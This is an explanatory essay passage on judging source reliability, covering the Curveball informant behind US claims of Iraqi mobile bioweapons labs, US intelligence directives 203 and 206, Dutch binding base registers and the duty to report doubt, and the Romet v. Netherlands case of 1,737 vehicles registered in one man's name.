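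A reader can't tell what went into a single probability. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a first report favours it by 4 to 1, so the officer marks the report 80%. A second, independent report favours the claim by 3 to 1. The officer combines the two to get 12 to 1 and marks the second report 92%. An analyst who treats the two marks as separate evidence will count the first report twice, multiplying 4 by 12 to get 48 to 1, or 98%. An analyst can make the same mistake with the number in the Admiralty Code, since it also depends on other reports. The separate letter at least lets a service downgrade a source that turns out to have lied, without working out how much of a combined figure depended on that source.

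The existing code is also short, and officers in many countries already know it. Samet's captains largely agreed on which grades were better, which is enough for deciding which report to read or check first, but not for deciding whether to act. Keeping the letter and replacing the number with a probability would probably capture most of the benefit, as long as the officer also lists the reports behind the figure.

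### An informant the Americans could not question

A grading scale helps little if the graders can't examine the source. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. His story became a large part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, investigated how that happened and reported in March 2005.

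The Germans questioned Curveball and would not give American intelligence officers direct access to him. They passed his information to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collected intelligence from people. The service sent other US agencies almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by those agencies, stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. According to the commission, virtually all the information on these facilities came from Curveball.

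Nobody on the American side took responsibility for judging Curveball's reliability. Defense HUMINT saw its job as passing on his reports and left the question to analysts. CIA analysts, who couldn't question him either, believed him largely because his account was detailed and technically feasible. Under the Admiralty Code, an informant with no record that anyone can assess should get an F. The analysts in effect based the letter, which grades the source, on the number, which grades the information. But Curveball was a chemical engineer and would have known how to make an invented weapons programme plausible.

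### Warnings that went only part of the way

Several people had doubts about Curveball well before the war.

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met Curveball, who seemed hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said that he spoke none | The official told CIA colleagues informally; the concerns reached operations managers by email on 4 February 2003 |
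| Early 2001 | The Germans described him as "out of control" and could not find him | The CIA's operations staff received the messages |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it thought much of his information was true | Analysts went on using his information |
| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator | The division's staff argued with analysts, who continued to defend him |
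| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad warned that the Germans had not been able to verify his information | The message went to headquarters |

The official who met Curveball in May 2000 was the only American to meet him before the war. The visit was meant to test Curveball's claim that he had been present at a fatal accident with a biological agent, but the medical results were inconclusive.

Satellite pictures also contradicted him. At one site, they showed a wall where he said trucks had driven in and out. Analysts suspected that Iraq had built the wall to deceive them. This was possible, since Iraq had often hidden things from inspectors, but if analysts can explain any contrary picture as deception, no picture can count as evidence against the informant.

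On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council and cited an eyewitness, who was Curveball. Powell did not know about the doubts. The division chief told the commission that he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet did not remember any such warning.

The warnings had little effect, partly because most readers of the formal reports never saw them. The reports went to many agencies, while people shared their doubts in conversations, emails and internal messages. The Germans were also more candid in private, and officially continued to support Curveball's information. Inside the CIA, the operations officers who distrusted him had no power to withdraw reports that another agency had issued.

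There was also little interest in the doubts about Curveball. When the official who had met him objected to a draft of Powell's speech, the deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. The Senate Intelligence Committee published the exchange in 2004. An organisation that has already decided to act has less reason to check the sources it will cite, but the speech was meant to persuade governments that had not yet decided.

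### Four sources, but little confirmation

Powell said that three other sources supported the claim. One was an Iraqi defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced to the DIA. The defector said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. In May 2002, Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator but failed to recall his report. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it went into the October estimate. Like the revocation of Nikon's certificates, the notice was separate from the material it was supposed to invalidate, and people who relied on that material didn't check for it.

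In June 2001, another asylum seeker gave a single report about transportable facilities. He retracted it in October 2003, seven months after the invasion began.

Before these reports were discredited, they seemed to confirm Curveball's claims because they came from different people. But the exile group wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and asylum seekers may hope that valuable information will help their cases. People who have never met can tell similar lies because they have similar motives. To judge whether sources are independent, an analyst has to consider both where each got the information and what each would gain from being believed.

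Circular reporting, a more direct problem, occurs when a claim reaches an analyst by a second route and looks like independent confirmation. Reports with one origin count only once, however many governments repeat them. Nearly 100 reports from one informant can look like confirmation, especially if other agencies quote them without naming the origin. Agreement between allies can have the same effect. The British government also described mobile laboratories in a public dossier in September 2002, but British intelligence had relied partly on Curveball.

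After the invasion, in April and May 2003, searchers found two trailers fitted with industrial equipment. Curveball looked at photographs and identified parts that resembled the ones he had described. On 28 May the CIA and the DIA called the trailers the strongest evidence so far that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme. The trailers made Curveball's story look true, although it was his story that had made them look like laboratories. Iraqi officials said the equipment made hydrogen for weather balloons, but the two agencies considered this a plausible cover story. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, concluded in 2004 that the officials were almost certainly right.

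CIA officers were finally able to question Curveball in March 2004. By then, investigators in Iraq had learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, just when he claimed to have begun working on the laboratories. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

### Directives 203 and 206

In 2007 the US director of national intelligence issued two directives on how analysts should handle evidence. Both were revised in January 2015.

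*The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) lists the five standards that Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets for analysis: objectivity, political independence, timeliness, use of the available intelligence sources, and good tradecraft. Tradecraft has nine parts, and the first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. Relevant factors include a source's access to the facts, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception. An honest description of Curveball as a source would have had to mention that American analysts could not question him.

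The directive also includes some of the numbers that critics of the Admiralty Code wanted. It assigns probability ranges to the words analysts use in their conclusions, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Analysts must state their confidence separately from the probability. Kelly and colleagues object that the two are related, since someone who puts an event at 99% can hardly have low confidence in that figure. Their objection is strongest for probabilities near 0% or 100%, but an analyst who puts a claim at 60% based on one untested informant has good reason to tell readers how easily another report could change the figure.

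Directive 206 requires finished reports to cite the original reports behind their main points and describe factors that affect the sources' quality. The two directives also encourage a source summary statement, a short passage that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies the sources most important to the conclusions. In 2002, readers could have learned from such a statement that the claim about mobile laboratories depended mainly on one man. A list of citations alone might have given them the opposite impression, because dozens of separate report numbers look like a lot of evidence.

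These rules don't guarantee that an analyst knows enough to follow them. A foreign service can conceal that two of its reports come from the same person, and a doubt raised over lunch leaves no record to cite. It is also hard to check whether a finished report meets the standards. When trained raters scored reports against them, individual scores were unreliable, and a dependable result required combining the scores of at least three raters. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tests Directive 203 on problems that already contain all the information needed to solve them. That is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but it leaves out the difficulty Curveball posed, because an analyst can reason well from a fabricated report.

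The citations are most useful after a source fails, because they show which conclusions relied on it. For example, a payment agent might record which letter led to each change in a supplier's account. If the finance department later learned that one of those letters was forged, the agent could find and stop every pending payment that relied on it.

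## Government registers that officials must use, and the Romet case

In the Curveball case, nobody on the American side took responsibility for deciding whether to believe the source. Dutch law settles this in advance for many facts about people and property by naming one register for each kind of fact, called a base register, and requiring public bodies to rely on it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019) counts ten base registers, including those for people, businesses and vehicles. Officials use them to levy taxes, award allowances and look for fraud.

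### The duty to use the register

The population register holds each resident's name, address, family ties and nationality, among other things, and municipalities keep it up to date. The main rules are in the population register law, the *Wet basisregistratie personen* (2013), as enacted and published in the Staatsblad, the official gazette.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | The government decides by decree which entries count as "authentic" |
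| 1.7 | A public body that needs such a fact for its work must use the entry in the register |
| 1.8 | People need not supply that fact again, unless the body needs it to establish their identity |
| 2.26 | The municipality places a note beside an entry that it is investigating or has found to be wrong |
| 2.34 | A public body with reasonable doubt about an authentic entry must report it to the municipality |

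Under article 1.7, the body does not have to use an entry if the entry carries a note under article 2.26, the body is itself reporting a doubt about it, another law provides otherwise, or strict use of the entry would prevent the body from doing its job properly.

The law also ranks the sources for the register's entries. For a birth or marriage abroad, the municipality must use a record in the Dutch civil registry if there is one. If there isn't, it uses a Dutch court ruling or a foreign record made to serve as proof, then any other official foreign document, and finally the person's own sworn statement. It may not accept the sworn statement if the person could probably obtain a better document.

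A registered address usually comes from the resident, because the municipality records the address the resident declares unless it is probably wrong. A tax official who looks up an address to check what a taxpayer wrote on a form may therefore be comparing two statements by the same taxpayer.

### What an official does about a wrong entry

Suppose a welfare official is assessing a woman who is registered at a flat in Utrecht, and the landlord writes that she moved out in March.

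1. The official checks whether the address already carries a note that the municipality is investigating it. If it does, the official need not use it, but must still report any doubt.
2. The official decides whether the doubt is reasonable. RvIG's *Wanneer terugmelden van afwijkende gegevens aan de BRP (gerede twijfel)* (2013), a circular from the interior minister, asks for a broad reading. A difference between the register and the body's own information is in principle enough, unless there is a plausible explanation. The woman may, for example, have given the office a temporary postal address while still living at the flat.
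3. The official reports the difference to the municipality, with the reason for the doubt, as the Staatsblad's *Besluit basisregistratie personen* (2013) requires. From then on, the official may decide the case on other evidence.
4. Within five working days, the municipality tells the official whether it has changed the entry or opened an investigation.
5. If it investigates, a municipal employee looks into the address and visits the flat if necessary. According to a parliamentary paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the municipality changes the entry only after the investigation has shown it to be wrong.
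6. The municipality tells the official the result.

The best feature of this procedure is that officials may depart from an entry only if they report it. They can't ignore an address they distrust and leave the next office to find the same problem. Once the municipality adds its note, other public bodies no longer have to use the address either. The note appears beside the entry itself, unlike the revocation of Nikon's certificates. An operator could copy this rule by letting a payment agent depart from the supplier record only if it sends the clerk a report.

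The exceptions remove the official's obligation to use the registered address but do not supply another one, so the official must establish the facts carefully, as Dutch administrative law generally requires. The decree's article on these reports also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and the woman may need her benefits before the municipality has visited the flat.

Organisations that handle a lot of personal data may have thousands of doubts to report. The Staatscourant (2023), another government gazette, describes a reform that lets bodies such as the tax authority send doubts about addresses to the interior minister, who supports the municipalities through a central facility. The minister's message to the municipality is automatic, but a person takes part in every step of the investigation that follows. This division seems sensible, since a computer can easily find two addresses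 that differ but can't visit them to check who lives there.

### 1,737 vehicles in one man's name

On 3 November 1995, Steven Romet of Maastricht told the police that someone had stolen his driving licence in September. He got a new one on 14 March 1997. Between those dates, the Dutch vehicle agency registered 1,737 vehicles in his name without his consent, apparently because people presented the stolen licence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012) describes what other authorities then did.

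| Authority | What it treated as settled | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Romet held the vehicles | Sent him large numbers of tax assessments |
| Public prosecutor | He was responsible for insuring them and for offences committed with them | Prosecuted and fined him many times |
| Courts | He owed the fines | Ordered him to pay, and had him detained when he didn't |
| Motor Traffic Guarantee Fund | Uninsured vehicles that had caused damage were his | Held him liable for the damage |
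| Welfare authorities | A man with so many vehicles had enough money | Stopped his benefits |

The agreement among these authorities provided no evidence, because they all relied on the same register. The welfare authorities probably had the best reason to doubt the register, since they had been paying Romet benefits. They took the vehicles as a sign of wealth when a mistake or fraud was much more likely.

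The law treated the registered person as the owner "subject to evidence to the contrary", and someone who received a fine could argue that another person had used the vehicle against their will. But Romet had to make that argument to each authority about its own decisions, while the agency could register several more vehicles in his name the next day.

The government held the registered person responsible partly because, under the earlier system, the police had to stop a vehicle to find out who was driving, which was not always possible. Another reason was "straw men", who took money to let other people register vehicles in their names and then disappeared or turned out to have no assets. A straw man might deny owning the vehicles just as a victim of theft would, so the authorities could hardly accept every denial.

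The government also argued that it couldn't refuse registrations just because someone already had many vehicles, since some people and companies legitimately have large numbers. That is a fair reason not to refuse automatically, but it doesn't explain why nobody phoned Romet after the first hundred registrations.

### What the court faulted

The Court found unanimously that the Netherlands had violated Romet's right to respect for his private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It identified the interference as the failure to invalidate his licence as soon as he reported it missing. It accepted that the failure had a basis in Dutch law, under which a missing licence stayed valid until its holder obtained a replacement. It also accepted that the system had a legitimate aim. It then had to decide whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

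The Court reasoned that, from the day of Romet's report, the authorities were "no longer entitled to be unaware" that someone other than Romet had the licence. The false registrations apparently stopped when the authorities invalidated it in 1997. Quick action was therefore possible, and the government had not shown why it could not have acted in 1995.

The two sides also disputed how much of the trouble was Romet's fault. The government pointed out that he had waited over a year to replace the licence and until 2004 to take effective action over the registrations. Romet replied that he couldn't afford a new licence at the time and had complained repeatedly. The Court declined to settle this, which seems right because invalidating the licence on the day of the report would have stopped the false registrations whether Romet was a careless victim, a diligent one or even a straw man. The drawback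 would have been small, since someone who found a lost licence a week later would only have had to buy a new one. Dutch law has worked this way since October 2006.

The Court awarded Romet €9,000 but rejected his claims for financial loss, including about €84,000 in lost benefits, because he had not documented them. It also rejected his complaint about detention. He could have challenged the fines in court, and by his own account the authorities' letters had not reached him because he had gone into hiding.

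### Correcting the past

The Court did not order the vehicle agency to correct its records retroactively. In 2004 the agency had cancelled the 240 registrations still in Romet's name, but only from that date. It argued, and the Dutch courts agreed, that backdating the cancellations would make the register less reliable and could undermine decisions that the tax authority and prosecutors had based on it.

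This argument does not separate what the register listed in 1996 from who really held the vehicles then. The listing matters for judging whether a prosecutor acted reasonably at the time, while the real holder matters for deciding whether Romet should get his money back. A register can serve both purposes by keeping the old entry and marking it as false. In the population register, for example, entries generally stay and the municipality adds a note to those it finds incorrect. Each authority would still have to reopen its own decisions. In 2005 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal favoured cancelling all of Romet's penalties in a single act, but according to his lawyer this never happened.

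Even the population register can, by design, show the wrong address for a past period. Residents must report a move within five days. If someone moves on 1 March but reports it on 1 June, the municipality records 1 June as the date of the move. This rule discourages people from inventing a convenient earlier date, but an office may then calculate three months of benefits from an address where the person no longer lived.

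### The European Union's authentic sources

The European Union's revised digital identity regulation, which took effect in May 2024, uses the similar term "authentic source". This is a repository or system, under the responsibility of a public body or private entity, that holds and provides information about a person, company or object. It must also either count as a primary source of that information or be recognized as authentic under EU or national law, including administrative practice.

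The regulation does not list the sources, leaving that mostly to the member states. Because its definition refers to "a primary source", two repositories could qualify for the same fact. The Dutch system avoids that conflict by naming a single register.

The regulation also differs in purpose, because it helps people prove facts to somebody else, whereas a Dutch official must use the population register whether or not the resident likes what it contains. It gave member states until late December 2026 to let approved providers of electronic attestations, which are signed digital statements about a person or company, check certain facts against public authentic sources at the user's request. These facts include address, age, gender, civil status, family composition, nationality, educational and professional qualifications, permits and licences, powers to represent someone else, and company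 data. The regulation has no counterpart to the Dutch duty to report doubt, so a provider that finds a discrepancy can refuse the attestation without reporting it to the register.

An electronic check of the licence's validity would not have protected Romet under the law of 1996, because his stolen licence was still valid.

### One shared error instead of ten separate ones

A single binding register spares people from giving every office the same information, and spares the offices from collecting it. It also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten offices each keep their own record of a person's address, and each record independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

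1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

but more than two will hardly ever be wrong at once. If all ten offices use one register with the same error rate, the chance of any trouble falls to 2%, but in that case all ten offices have the wrong address. The average number of offices in error is 0.2 either way. Most people are better off with the single register, and a few are much worse off, because they can no longer point to nine offices that have the address right.

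A shared register should also have a lower error rate than separate ones, because every office that uses it can notice mistakes and one correction fixes the record for all of them. This advantage depends on officials reporting their doubts and on someone repairing the consequences of errors.

*Grip op gegevens* (2019), the full report by the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found the second part especially weak. Retroactive correction was possible only to a very limited extent, partly because authorities had already acted on the wrong data. None of the registers it examined let people trace online which public bodies had used their data, so someone with a wrong entry might not know whom to ask for a new decision. The report describes a woman who for years received traffic fines and tax demands for cars that weren't hers. She eventually had to pay nothing, but the National Ombudsman criticised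 the agencies because each had looked for an error only in its own system.

The auditors checked six recommendations they had made in 2014 and found that the government had partly carried out three and had not carried out the other three. One of the latter was to create a central desk with the authority to get errors fixed across several registers. The minister still did not plan to create one, arguing that individual organisations should remain responsible. In November 2020, after a parliamentary motion, the government announced in a letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Modernisering Gemeentelijke Basisadministratie persoonsgegevens (GBA)* (2020), that it was setting up the desk. It opened the following year.

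The auditors also found that the government had only partly improved the means of reporting suspected errors, but they did not count how often officials report doubts or how often a report leads to a correction. A low number of reports could mean that a municipality's records are accurate or that its officials do not bother to report errors. To find out which, somebody would have to visit a random sample of addresses, count the wrong entries, and check how many of them an official had already reported.
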